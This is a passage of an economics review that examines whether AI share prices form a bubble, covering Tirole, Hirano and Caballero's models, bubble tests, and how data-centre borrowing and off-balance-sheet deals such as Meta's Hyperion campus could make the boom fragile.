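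Under Tirole's condition, saving by the rich could also make bubbles possible that were impossible before, by lowering interest rates. Whether returns in the United States are below the growth rate, as the condition requires, depends on the return used. The 30-year real rate was below the economy's long-run growth rate of about 2.1% a year at the end of 2022 but above it by March 2026. The average real return on American assets was 4.2% in 2024, twice the growth rate, and a fall of 0.4 points would close only about a fifth of that gap.

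### A bubble that everyone expects to burst

Tirole's condition fits assets that pay nothing, such as paper money, better than shares. Payouts from shares tend to grow with the economy, and a theorem by Santos and Woodford rules out bubbles when payouts remain a significant part of total income. Hirano and colleagues look for a way around this theorem that also produces a bubble everyone knows will end.

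In the simplest version of their model, young people earn income, save a fixed fraction of it, and buy all the shares from the old. The total price of the shares therefore equals total saving, whatever dividends they pay. The economy begins with uneven growth, when incomes rise faster than dividends. Each year there is some chance that it switches permanently to balanced growth, when the two rise together. After the switch, shares trade at their fundamental value. Before the switch, the price must contain a bubble if two conditions hold.

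- Dividends must shrink towards nothing relative to the price while uneven growth continues.
- The fall in share prices at the switch must become more and more severe the longer the boom lasts.

Investors hold the shares because the returns during the boom are high enough to make up for the eventual loss. Nobody knows when the switch will happen, so investors cannot identify a last buyer and reason backward from there. The chance of a switch affects how long the bubble lasts but not whether it exists. In many earlier models, a bubble could not exist if it was likely to burst soon.

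Hirano and colleagues then add a new technology such as AI. Skilled workers can either make products or do research and start companies, whose shares they sell to the public. At first, new knowledge helps knowledge-intensive work much more than routine work. More and more skilled workers move into research, and the dividends from current production shrink relative to share prices. When the technology matures and helps both kinds of work equally, the bubble collapses. The knowledge remains, so wages and output are higher after a later collapse than after an earlier one, although the fall is larger.

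The bubble exists only if investors are unusually tolerant of risk. Economists measure risk aversion by how much more a dollar is worth to people when they become poorer. At a value of 1, halving someone's spending doubles what a dollar is worth to her, and at 4 it makes a dollar worth 16 times as much. The bubble requires a value below 1, but many models of share prices assume values well above that. Above 1, investors care so much about the crash that most of a share's value to them comes from what it still pays afterwards, which is part of its fundamental value.

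The model also doesn't fit the idea that wealth concentration inflates AI shares. In it, prices grow faster than dividends because savers' income from wages and the sale of new companies grows faster than dividends. If AI moved income from wages to profits, dividends would grow faster than wages, and the first condition would fail. Hirano and colleagues offer a reason why a technology boom might create a bubble, but a falling labour share is not the cause of the bubble in their model.

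### Learning about a new technology

Share prices can also soar and crash while staying equal to fundamental value. Suppose investors require a 7% annual return and think an AI company's payouts are equally likely to grow at 1% or 5% a year. By the formula, the share would be worth 17 times its payout in the first case and 50 times in the second, so it sells for about 33 times. If investors were certain of 3% growth, the average of the two rates, they would pay only 25 times. Uncertainty about growth makes the share more valuable because 5% growth would raise its value by more than 1% growth would lower it.

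Investors then learn which case is true. If growth turns out to be 1%, the price halves. The earlier price was fair given what investors knew at the time, even though it looks like a bubble in hindsight.

In a 2009 model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, share prices can fall even when a new technology succeeds. While only a few companies use the technology, investors can spread the risk of failure by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, they cannot avoid the risk and demand a higher return. If payouts grow 5% a year, a rise in the required return from 7% to 8% cuts the price from 50 times the payout to 33. Caballero also models investors learning about a technology and adds the effects of saving, but his investors start with a belief that is wrong on average.

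That difference affects what counts as a bubble. If investors are too optimistic about payouts, the price is above what an accurate forecast would justify, even though nobody is paying for the chance to resell. Wang and Chen list several reasons such errors can last. For example, people tend to expect recent gains to continue, and investors who think a share is overpriced often find it hard or risky to bet against it.

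### AI shares as insurance

Investors may also buy AI shares to protect themselves against AI. Someone who fears losing her job to software could hold shares in the companies that would profit. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen (2026) calculates how much this could add to prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents generated most of the paper.

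In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. If it happens, total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it is cut in half, so her own consumption falls by 25%. With the risk aversion of 4 that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to her. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. She will accept a high price for AI shares because they pay most when she most needs the money.

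| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares, price to dividend | Other shares, price to dividend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

Investors rely on listed AI shares because they cannot buy the stakes that founders and early backers hold, or shares in companies that do not exist yet. If they could, most of the extra value would disappear. The extra value also shrinks if the leap might cause human extinction, because the shares provide no insurance if everyone dies. If the leap has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the ratio in the last row falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

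A weakness of the insurance explanation is that the people with the most to lose from displacement live on wages and own few shares, while the rich households that own most shares stand to gain from AI. Chen's model has one typical investor who both sets share prices and loses from the leap. In Maresca's second model, workers who fear displacement buy safe assets instead. Insurance may explain why some well-paid professionals hold AI shares, but it probably does not explain much of the market's value.

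### Telling the explanations apart

If low interest rates were the main cause of high AI share prices, government bonds and other assets with distant payouts should be expensive too, but long-term bonds are cheap in 2026. If the cause were a growing appetite for shares, ownership records should show investors moving out of bonds, and later returns on shares should be low.

In a bubble of the kind Hirano and colleagues describe, prices should rise faster than payouts for as long as the bubble lasts. During 2026, forecast profits for the S&P 500 rose much faster than its price, which is evidence against such a bubble in the index. Forecasts are weaker evidence than actual payouts, though, because when investors are too optimistic, analysts are likely to be too.

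If investors are learning, AI shares should rise or fall sharply on news about whether the technology makes money. If they are buying insurance, the shares should rise on bad news for workers. They should also fall relative to other shares if companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sold shares to the public, or if governments credibly promised to compensate people who lose their jobs. Andrews and Farboodi's study of model releases does little to distinguish the two explanations, since the S&P 500 and Nvidia behaved around the releases much as they did at other times.

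### Why bubble tests fail in a technology boom

Many central banks look for bubbles with a statistical test developed by Phillips, Shi and Yu. It assumes that a share price normally follows something close to a random walk, in which the next percentage change does not depend on how high the price already is. In a bubble, a higher price leads to a larger percentage rise. Researchers apply the test to many overlapping stretches of data to find periods of this explosive growth.

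A new technology can produce the same pattern without a bubble. Suppose it raises dividend growth a little at first, then a lot, and then less as everyone adopts it. Investors who see this coming will raise their valuations faster and faster as the best years approach. Chen and colleagues simulated share prices of this kind, without bubbles. The test should have given a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it gave one in 93% of them when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to the price-dividend ratio.

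To correct for this, they estimated how share prices had moved with productivity, spending on information technology and patents before each boom, then tested only the part of the price that these measures did not predict. For the Nasdaq in the dot-com years, the ordinary test signalled a bubble in May 1996 and again from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test signalled one only from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally from 2020 to 2025, the adjusted test detected no bubble in the index, though there were signs of explosive growth in the shares of Tesla and Apple.

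The dot-com result is stronger evidence than the AI result. High share prices encourage companies to buy computers and file patents, so adjusting prices for computers and patents can also remove part of a real bubble. The dot-com signal is convincing because it survives this adjustment, while the lack of a signal for AI only limits how large a bubble could be. The estimated link between prices and technology was also unstable in both periods, and the data end before the profit forecasts of 2026.

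Eugene Fama has argued that any test of whether markets price shares correctly also tests the researcher's assumptions about the return investors should expect, so a failed test can mean that either the prices or the assumptions are wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and better statistics would not remove it.

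## Caballero's model of an AI boom that outlives its own overvaluation

In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation recorded on 12 November, the economist Jared Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" but expects it to raise productivity significantly. Caballero's model describes an economy in which both are true. Investors overpay for AI capital, but they can fund so much of it that the economy stays richer after prices fall.

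Caballero, Farhi and Hammour developed the idea in *Speculative Growth* (2004, final version 2006) to explain the American expansion of the 1990s. In their model, shares are expensive because investors expect plenty of money to be available for investment in the future. High prices lead companies to invest, and the resulting growth brings in the money investors were counting on. This can happen if technical progress makes equipment cheaper, for example, or if the expansion itself makes it easier for companies to raise funds. Such a boom can leave people better off, but it can also crash, and a crash is more likely if a bubble forms.

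In an earlier paper also called *Speculative Growth*, Caballero and Hammour (2002) point out that a bubble in productive capital, unlike one in an asset that produces nothing, encourages companies to build things.

### What AI capital earns

Caballero divides capital into two kinds. People work with conventional capital, such as buildings and machines. AI capital, such as a data centre running trained models, does work that people would otherwise do. With *K*ₐ units of AI capital, the economy has

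*N* = 1 + *γK*ₐ

units of labour. People supply 1 of these, and *γ* is the amount of labour that each unit of AI capital adds. Firms combine this labour with conventional capital *K*c to produce output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*c^*α* × *N*^(1−*α*)

*A* measures productivity, and *α* is the share of output that owners would receive without AI.

Normally, each extra machine earns less than the one before, because the same workers have to run more machines. AI prevents this for a while. Firms can split their spending between machines and AI labour to run them, so every machine has as much labour as before. The yearly payout on a unit of capital then stays flat at *γ* times the wage, which is what a firm would have paid people to do the same work. The payout starts falling again only once firms have installed all the AI capital they can use. That limit depends on data, electricity and how much change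 organisations can absorb.

### What owners require

Workers in the model own nothing and spend their whole wage. A separate group owns all the capital. These owners value being wealthy for its own sake, which is a simple way of giving them a wealth-saving motive. In the long run, they require a real return of

*R* = *ρ*/(1 + *θW*)

*W* is their wealth, *ρ* is the rate at which they discount the future, and *θ* is the strength of the wealth-saving motive. If *θ* is zero, they require a return of *ρ* however wealthy they are. If *ρ* is 8% and *θ* is 0.5, they require 4% when their wealth is 2 and 2% when it is 6.

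Investment depends on Tobin's *q*, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. The capital stock grows each year by

*ψ* × ln(*q*) − *δ*

where *δ* is the fraction of capital that wears out and *ψ* measures how strongly building responds to prices. With *δ* at 5% and *ψ* at 0.5, owners replace exactly what wears out when *q* is 1.105. At a *q* of 1.2, the stock grows by about 4% a year. Whatever the size of the economy, *q* must come back to 1.105 in the long run, because otherwise capital would keep growing or shrinking. In this model, an unusually high price is always temporary.

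### Three levels of capital

Capital can stay at the same level only if its payout covers the cost of holding it, which is wear plus the return owners require:

payout = *q* × (*δ* + *R*)

As capital grows, the payout falls, levels off, then falls again. The cost of holding capital falls throughout because owners are getting richer. The payout and the cost can therefore be equal at three different levels of capital.

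Caballero's numerical example is small because he chose it only to draw his diagrams. The table applies his formulas to a larger case, in which AI can eventually do twice as much work as all human workers. The parameter values, which are not his and do not describe any real country, are *α* = 1/3, *γ* = 0.5, *A* = 0.27, *δ* = 0.05, *ψ* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.08, *θ* = 0.5, and at most 4 units of AI capital.

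| | Low state | Threshold | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital | 0.65 | 2.80 | 14.99 |
| AI capital | 0 | 1.20 | 4 |
| Real interest rate | 5.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 42% | 22% |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 116 | 178 |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 185 | 535 |
| Share of output spent on replacing worn-out capital | 15% | 36% | 66% |

In the low state, firms use no AI because labour is still cheap relative to machines. In the high state, they use as much as they can. The economy cannot settle at the threshold between the two. Slightly above it, capital earns more than its owners require, so they build more, get richer and accept an even lower return. Slightly below it, capital earns too little and the capital stock shrinks.

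The high state exists only if AI can do enough work, which in this case means AI labour must be able to reach about 60% of the human workforce. Below that, the payout starts falling before owners are rich enough to accept it.

### Why accurate investors never start building

Suppose the economy starts in the low state and investors forecast correctly. To reach the high state, the capital stock has to grow past 1, the level at which firms first use AI. At that level, a unit of capital earns 3.1% after wear, but owners require 5.2%, so they would not pay even the resting price for it and the capital stock would shrink. At a capital stock of 5, a unit still earns 3.1%, but owners are much richer and require only 2.1%, so building would make sense. The economy cannot reach 5 because it would have to pass 1 first.

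Caballero shows that if investors forecast correctly, the economy stays in the low state, even though they know the high state is worth reaching. If they bid up prices today, payouts along the way would be so low that the price would have to keep rising to give holders the return they want. The rising price would call for more and more building, and eventually owners would have nothing left to spend.

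### How a mistaken belief can carry the economy across

Now suppose investors believe that capital earns *x* more per year than it really does. This perceived excess return raises the price they will pay, which leads to more building. In the larger case, *x* must be at least 3.1 percentage points at the start, more than the 2-point gap between what capital earns at 1 and what owners require. It must exceed the gap because owners who earn a low return have less to spend, and people with little to spend care less about adding to their wealth.

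The extra return never arrives, so investors gradually stop believing in it. Caballero uses a standard formula for learning from noisy evidence:

*x* = *x*₀/(1 + *h*₀*t*)

*x*₀ is the initial belief, *t* is time in years, and *h*₀ is the initial speed of learning. The belief halves after 1/*h*₀ years and falls to a quarter of its initial value after 3/*h*₀ years. The decline slows because each new observation changes investors' minds less as evidence accumulates.

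As capital accumulates, the boom also requires less optimism to continue. The required belief stays at 3.1 points until capital reaches 1, falls to 1.4 points at a capital stock of 2, and is zero at the threshold of 2.8. The boom succeeds if capital reaches the threshold before the actual belief drops below the required level. After that, prices can fall without reversing the capital buildup.

In Caballero's example, investors start with a belief of 5 points, although 0.29 would be enough to open the path. The boom succeeds if the belief takes 20 years to halve. If it halves in one year, the boom fails even though the belief stays above 0.29 points for 16 years, because a small belief raises the price only slightly and building is too slow. Caballero also proves that if investors learn fast enough, no initial optimism is large enough for the boom to succeed, because owners can't finance building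 faster than their income allows.

Caballero's proof gives a minimum time for the crossing by assuming that owners put everything they have into building. This minimum is about 4 years in his example and about 30 in the larger case. In the larger case, investors would also have to overestimate returns by more than 3.1 points for at least the first nine years, and the current boom is four years old.

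The capital that owners must add to reach the threshold differs just as much, from about half a year's output in Caballero's example to about ten years' output in the larger case. In the May version, Caballero cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that announced and planned American data-centre projects could cost $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032. That is about 2.8% of GDP a year, or about a fifth of one year's output in total. Neither example is fitted to data, so this comparison doesn't show that the real boom is too small to reach the threshold. The answer depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured.

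### Interest rates, and what the rich contribute

During the boom, the real interest rate equals the return investors think they will earn, which is the actual return plus *x*. In the larger case, suppose the price jumps from 1.105 to 1.19 and investors expect 4 extra points of return (*x* = 4). Ignoring later changes in the price, capital actually earns 5.1%, a little less than before because it costs more. But owners think it earns 9.1%, so nobody would lend for less, and the interest rate rises from 5.9% to 9.1%. Caballero attributes the rise to the demand for investment, which owners have to fund by postponing their own spending.

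The interest rate falls below its starting level only after the new capital has made owners much richer. Most of the concentration of wealth therefore results from the boom, and can't have started it by lowering the rate.

The saving habits of the rich still matter to the boom. In the 24 June version, Caballero sets *θ* to zero, which removes the wealth-saving motive, and finds that optimism would then raise the interest rate by exactly *x* and leave prices and investment unchanged. Owners who expect a higher return have a reason to save more, since each dollar will grow faster, and a reason to spend more, since they expect to be richer. Without the wealth-saving motive, the two cancel out, and optimism frees no money for building. When the motive is present, optimistic owners save more, and this pays for the construction.

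A stronger motive also reduces how optimistic investors must be for a boom to occur. In the larger case, doubling *θ* to 1 lowers the required optimism from 3.1 points to 1.4. At a *θ* of about 1.4, the low state disappears, and the economy grows to the high state even if investors make no mistakes. So in this model, more saving by the rich makes overvaluation less necessary for a boom, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that their savings inflate a bubble.

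### Who loses in a crash

If the belief fades too early, the price drops at once to what investors with accurate beliefs would pay. That price is below the resting level, so owners replace only part of the capital that wears out, and the capital stock slowly shrinks back to where it began.

Owners bear the loss because they bought at prices that depended on the belief and cut their own spending to pay for the build-out. Caballero calls the extra return "a return that is priced but never paid". Stronger optimism increases their loss. Because the belief fades, it has to start well above the minimum, which means a higher price and deeper spending cuts at the beginning. In the June version, Caballero shows that a strong enough initial belief leaves owners worse off than if they had stayed in the low state.

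Workers never earn less than at the start. Wages depend on the amount of conventional capital per unit of labour, human or AI. In the larger case, wages rise by 16% before firms begin to use AI. They stay flat while AI labour grows from nothing to twice the human workforce, then rise by another 54% as firms keep adding machines after AI is fully deployed. If the boom fails, wages return to their initial level.

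### What changed between versions

Caballero's model treated high valuations as a correct forecast until May 2026. In the version of 13 May, he writes that they are "not a symptom of irrational exuberance". If investors became optimistic together, prices would jump, companies would build, and the results would justify the optimism. The danger was a loss of confidence, which could cause a crash even though nobody had made a mistake.

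The 11 June version replaces this with the mistaken belief. Caballero now finds that no correct forecast leads from the low state to the high one, and that speculation "validates a destination, not a price". In the 2006 model, a correct forecast did connect the two states.

A change in method probably explains the reversal. In May, Caballero approximated owners' spending during the boom. Since June, he has derived it from the same preferences that determine their long-run saving. The newer calculation is more consistent, but a conclusion that can change so much in a month may depend on details of owners' spending that nobody knows well.

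Caballero changed the wording again in the July version. In June, he had described investors as extrapolating from an early impression of high returns. He now describes them as learning about a new technology from an optimistic starting point. He also notes that the disappointment can be seen as bad luck under real uncertainty, in which case investors may have been reasonable to pay what they did.

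These changes affect whether the boom counts as a bubble. In the May version, prices matched fundamental value as long as optimism lasted, so there was no bubble in the strict sense. In the versions since June, prices exceed what an accurate forecast would justify. In every version, the saving of rich owners helps sustain a high state, where the interest rate is lower than it was at the start.

### Tests of the assumptions

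Caballero's model contains no empirical estimates, and he presents his figures only as illustrations. In his own example, AI adds at most 7% to the workforce. Capital grows by a third, the real rate falls from 3.0% to 2.6%, the workers' share of income drops from 67% to 62%, and wages rise by 3.5%. In the larger case, the real rate falls by 5 points. Published estimates of how much inequality has lowered interest rates over several decades range from half a point to one point, so the 0.4-point fall in the small example is much closer to experience. The larger case is also odd because two-thirds of output goes into replacing worn-out capital.

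The boom's permanent benefit depends on the high state, which may not exist, and this is a serious weakness. Caballero notes in the May version that the high state can disappear if capital becomes obsolete faster or borrowing gets more expensive. In the larger case, it disappears if the rate at which capital wears out rises from 5% to more than about 6.3% a year. Adding 1.5 percentage points to the return that owners require has the same effect, and in Caballero's own example 0.2 points would be enough. AI chips last only a few years, so they wear out several times faster than 5% a year, although the buildings and power supplies around them last longer.

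The price boom in the model is also small. Owners in the larger case can never push the price of capital more than about 10% above its resting level, because they would have nothing left to spend. The S&P 500, by contrast, rose by 80% in less than four years. Part of the difference is that *q* in the model measures what a data centre is worth compared with the cost of building it. The share prices of AI companies also reflect expected profits from software, brands and a lack of competitors, which the model leaves out.

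The same gap makes it hard to say what a fall in share prices means. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026), published on 21 November, reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing did not end a sell-off of technology shares that had already lasted weeks. In the model, a gradual decline is harmless if capital has passed the threshold, and a sudden collapse means it has not. But nobody can observe the threshold, and real investors can suddenly lose faith in a technology that has already been built. If that happened in the model after capital had passed the threshold, the price would drop but the capital would stay.

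Caballero assumes that the speed of learning doesn't depend on how much companies build. In practice, every new data centre produces evidence about what customers will pay for AI. Faster construction could therefore bring disappointment sooner, making it harder for capital to reach the threshold in time.

All owners in the model are also alike and share one belief, so nobody can sell overpriced shares to someone more optimistic, and every owner loses in proportion to what she holds. In reality, founders and early employees can sell while prices are high, as some OpenAI employees have done. Some later buyers are pension funds and people saving for retirement, so part of the loss could fall on workers.

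The result that wages never fall depends on two further assumptions. One is that everyone always has a job, which rules out the layoffs that would come with a recession. The other is that conventional capital grows alongside AI. If firms in the larger case built the 1.2 units of AI capital they have at the threshold but kept conventional capital at 1, wages would fall by about 14%, because the same conventional capital would be spread over more labour. Data centres may already be displacing housebuilding, and if they also displaced factories and machinery, wages could fall.

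Nobody in the model borrows. Owners pay for all construction by spending less, so a mistaken belief makes them poorer but can't make anyone default.

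## How data-centre credit makes the boom fragile

Caballero's model leaves out borrowing, but companies building data centres borrow heavily, and lenders that lose money on those loans can spread the damage to the rest of the economy by cutting credit. The harm from a fall in AI prices therefore depends on how much of the construction is financed by loans and on who has promised to repay them.

### How much the builders spend and borrow

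Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at first paid for AI construction mostly out of their own profits, but their plans have outgrown those profits. In February 2026, Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion during the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, a total of $490 billion to $520 billion. Their operations brought in about $420 billion in cash in 2025, enough to cover 81% to 86% of those plans. Cash income has kept growing, but the companies also pay dividends and buy back shares, so a fair guess is that this group will borrow around a fifth of the planned investment.

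Other builders borrow a much larger share of the cost, and total borrowing has jumped. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes these figures from the Federal Reserve's November stability report. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds issued in 2026 by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. Another estimate, using a different definition, puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at $599 billion.

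*AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026) compares fundraising for AI with fundraising for everything else in roughly the first half of 2026. Slok is an economist at Apollo, an investment firm with a large lending business. In the table, investment-grade bonds come from companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, and high-yield bonds come from companies they consider more likely to.

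| Market | AI | Everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | $220 billion | $33 billion | 87% |
| Investment-grade bonds | $140 billion | $146 billion | 49% |
| High-yield bonds | $21 billion | $34 billion | 38% |

Slok's figures are net of repayments on old bonds, which is probably part of the reason his 49% is higher than the Fed's 31%.

These totals miss much of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. The public debt tied to advanced computing already exceeds $1.1 trillion, and 樊 reports that the Fed considers the full amount hard to measure because of large private deals.

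Slok thinks hyperscalers' bonds have helped push up yields on US government bonds that mature in two to seven years. If he is right, the hyperscalers are making credit scarcer, and the boom does not depend on abundant savings having made borrowing cheap.

### One deal, step by step

Meta's Hyperion campus in northeastern Louisiana shows how a company can get a data centre without recording the debt that paid for it. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) gives the main terms of the deal.

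Meta holds 20% of the joint venture that owns the campus, and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold the other 80%. Beignet, a company created for the deal, borrowed roughly $27 billion by selling bonds. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this is about 90% of the project's value, so the owners' own money is only about $3 billion. PIMCO's funds bought about $18 billion of the bonds.

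Meta will rent the campus, and its rent will help pay the bondholders. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years. If it does, the campus goes up for sale, and under a residual value guarantee, Meta must pay the difference if the price is below an agreed floor. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts this guarantee at $28 billion, slightly more than the whole bond issue.

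| Party | Role | What its accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tenant, guarantor and 20% owner | Its stake, and a lease once the buildings are in use |
| Funds managed by Blue Owl | 80% owners | Their stake |
| Beignet | Borrower | About $27 billion of debt |
| PIMCO's funds and other bondholders | Lenders | The bonds, as assets |

Under American accounting rules, a company does not record a lease until it can use the building. Even then, it records only the rent for the period in which it cannot cancel, plus any renewals it is reasonably certain to make. Meta could therefore record about four years of rent for a campus it may occupy for more than 20. It has to record the guarantee only if it thinks it will probably have to pay.

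Meta's right to leave is worth less than it appears. Meta would be most likely to want to leave if demand for AI had fallen, but few other companies would then want a giant data centre, so the sale price would probably be well below the floor. If the floor were $25 billion and the campus sold for $10 billion, Meta would owe the $15 billion difference. In bad times, Meta must therefore either keep paying rent or pay a large sum to stop, much as if it had borrowed the money itself.

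Bondholders are therefore relying mainly on Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the project has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 due on the debt, so an 11% fall in that cash would use up the margin. The bonds had a strong A+ rating but paid 6.58% a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. On $27 billion, that is almost $1.8 billion in interest each year.

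Meta has used a similar structure for a data-centre campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds run by BlackRock own 80% of the campus, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla sold about $12.5 billion of bonds to help build it.

### What the official counts include

An off-balance-sheet commitment is a binding promise to pay that accounting rules do not count as debt. Besides leases and guarantees like Meta's, the main kind is a take-or-pay contract, in which a customer agrees to pay for a set amount of computing power, chips or electricity even if it doesn't use them.

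In November 2026, two central banks published totals for the most that large technology companies could have to pay. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), citing the Fed's stability report in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, put the total for seven companies at more than $3 trillion. The ECB's total, which also includes Anthropic, is more than $4 trillion. The rating agency Moody's had earlier counted only leases.

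| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic | The five largest US hyperscalers |
| Date of figures | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | End of 2025 |
| What it counts | Over $1 trillion of leases not yet begun; over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Total off-balance-sheet commitments | Data-centre leases not yet begun |
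| Total | Over $3 trillion | Over $4 trillion | $662 billion |

The seven companies have about $800 billion in recorded debt. Barr said that the other commitments had grown faster, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

Adding the trillions to the recorded debt would overstate what the companies owe. The Fed adds up future payments without discounting them. For example, a lease that costs $10 billion a year for 15 years adds $150 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth only about $104 billion today. The Fed counts guarantees at their maximum, although many will never cost anything. Some promises may also be between companies in the sample, so that one company's obligation is another's income.

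The companies still can't easily escape these promises. In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, Puga and five co-authors at the ECB (2026) consider them economically similar to debt. They expect that if earnings disappointed, the debt behind the construction would gradually move onto the large companies' own balance sheets. Something similar happened to Citigroup in December 2007, when it took back $49 billion of assets from vehicles it had set up outside its accounts.

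### Who supplies the money

The safest debt, bonds issued directly by hyperscalers, goes mostly to the usual buyers of corporate bonds, such as insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. According to the Fed, holders of the riskier debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies. Business development companies are funds that lend to private businesses and sell their shares to the public, often to wealthy individuals.

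A single loan can involve several of these groups. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, borrowed $7.5 billion from a group that included the Canadian pension manager CDPQ and funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. Ordinary savers can also own some of CoreWeave's debt through mutual funds. In August 2026, one Fidelity fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, more than 1.6% of its portfolio.

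Banks lend to data centres both directly and through other lenders. The Fed estimates that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That figure overstates their exposure to data centres, because it covers large technology companies in general, along with utilities, data-centre developers and private credit funds. Many of these borrowers would repay their loans even if AI failed.

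Economists have seldom measured how much of this money comes from concentrated private wealth. The clearest route is through shares, since the profits that hyperscalers spend on data centres belong to their shareholders. The top 1% own about 51% of the shares that American households hold. If hyperscalers invest $700 billion in a year and pay for 80% of it themselves, and American households own about 60% of their shares, then roughly $170 billion of that investment comes from the top 1%.

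The debt is much harder to trace. A data-centre bond in a life insurer's portfolio may back the retirement savings of people who are not rich, while the insurer's profits go to its shareholders. Apollo owns a large life insurer, Athene. Rich households lend more directly when they buy shares in private credit funds, but those funds also take money from pension funds and insurers, and lend to many businesses besides AI. The whole American private credit market was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, according to ECB figures reported by the Catalan newspaper Ara.

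Economists would need private loan records, which are mostly confidential, to trace data-centre debt the way Mian, Straub and Sufi traced household and government debt. Without those records, the evidence supports only a weak version of link 4 of the chain. Rich people own much of what is paying for AI, but nobody has shown that their extra saving is the reason builders can borrow so much.

### Chips that lose value faster than loans shrink

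AI chips have a useful life of four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow. A company that borrows to buy them must repay most of the loan before newer chips make the old ones nearly worthless.

Suppose a company borrows $7 billion towards buying $10 billion of chips and repays the loan in five instalments of $1.4 billion. The lender can seize the chips if the company stops paying. The table compares the remaining loan with the value of the chips under two assumptions, in billions of dollars.

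| End of year | Loan remaining | Chips, if they lose 40% of their value each year | Chips, if they lose $2 billion each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the chips lose 40% of their value each year, they are worth less than the outstanding loan after two years. A lender that seized and sold them then would lose $0.6 billion, or 14% of what it was owed. It would probably lose more, because a borrower is most likely to default when the whole industry is struggling and others are selling chips too. If the chips sold for 30% less than their normal value, the lender would lose about $1.7 billion, or 40% of what it was owed.

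If the collateral loses a steady $2 billion in value each year, as accountants typically assume, the lender stays covered throughout. The result depends on how fast the collateral loses value in the early years, and the break-even point in this example is a fall of about 35% a year.

Rents for Nvidia's H100, a popular AI chip, fell from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to between $2 and $3 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. But a severe shortage had raised the 2023 price, so the fall probably overstates how fast chips normally lose value. A new shortage could also keep older chips valuable for longer.

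The lender loses money on a shortfall in the chips' value only if the borrower stops paying, so the customer's contract matters as much as the chips. One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. In the example, if the customer left after three years, the company would still owe $2.8 billion on chips worth $2.2 billion and would have to find a new customer at that year's rents.

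Chip makers reduce this risk by guaranteeing what the chips will be worth, which encourages lenders to finance the buyers. Nvidia has also agreed that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. This protects lenders by moving the loss to a stronger company, but Nvidia would have to pay when demand was weak and it was selling fewer chips.

### A few customers behind many deals

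An investor who owns bonds from a Louisiana campus and a Texas campus has spread her risk less than it might seem, because Meta's rent supports both. Schmedders notes that the rating agency S&P has lowered its outlook to negative for Meta and for the vehicles that financed the two campuses.

Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. OpenAI, in turn, accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of signed orders for cloud and other business services that Microsoft had not yet delivered at the end of that year. A setback at OpenAI could therefore affect Microsoft, the firms that rent extra capacity to it, such as CoreWeave, and the lenders to those firms.

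Schmedders argues that this could cause trouble even if no large customer defaults. If a hyperscaler merely cut its spending plans, investors might mark down the debt of several projects at once, and lenders might then refuse to refinance old loans or fund new ones. Projects still under construction would be the most vulnerable because they have no rent coming in.

PIMCO bought the Meta debt and another $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026, but by late October it had sold about half of both holdings at a profit. The bonds' prices then fell as other companies issued large amounts of new debt. The debt PIMCO sold is still in the financial system, held by other investors.

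### Suppliers that finance their buyers

Circular financing can make a supplier look more profitable than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab for shares, and the lab spends the money on the chip maker's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit before other costs. But its $10 billion has simply come back, so in effect it has swapped chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares in the lab.

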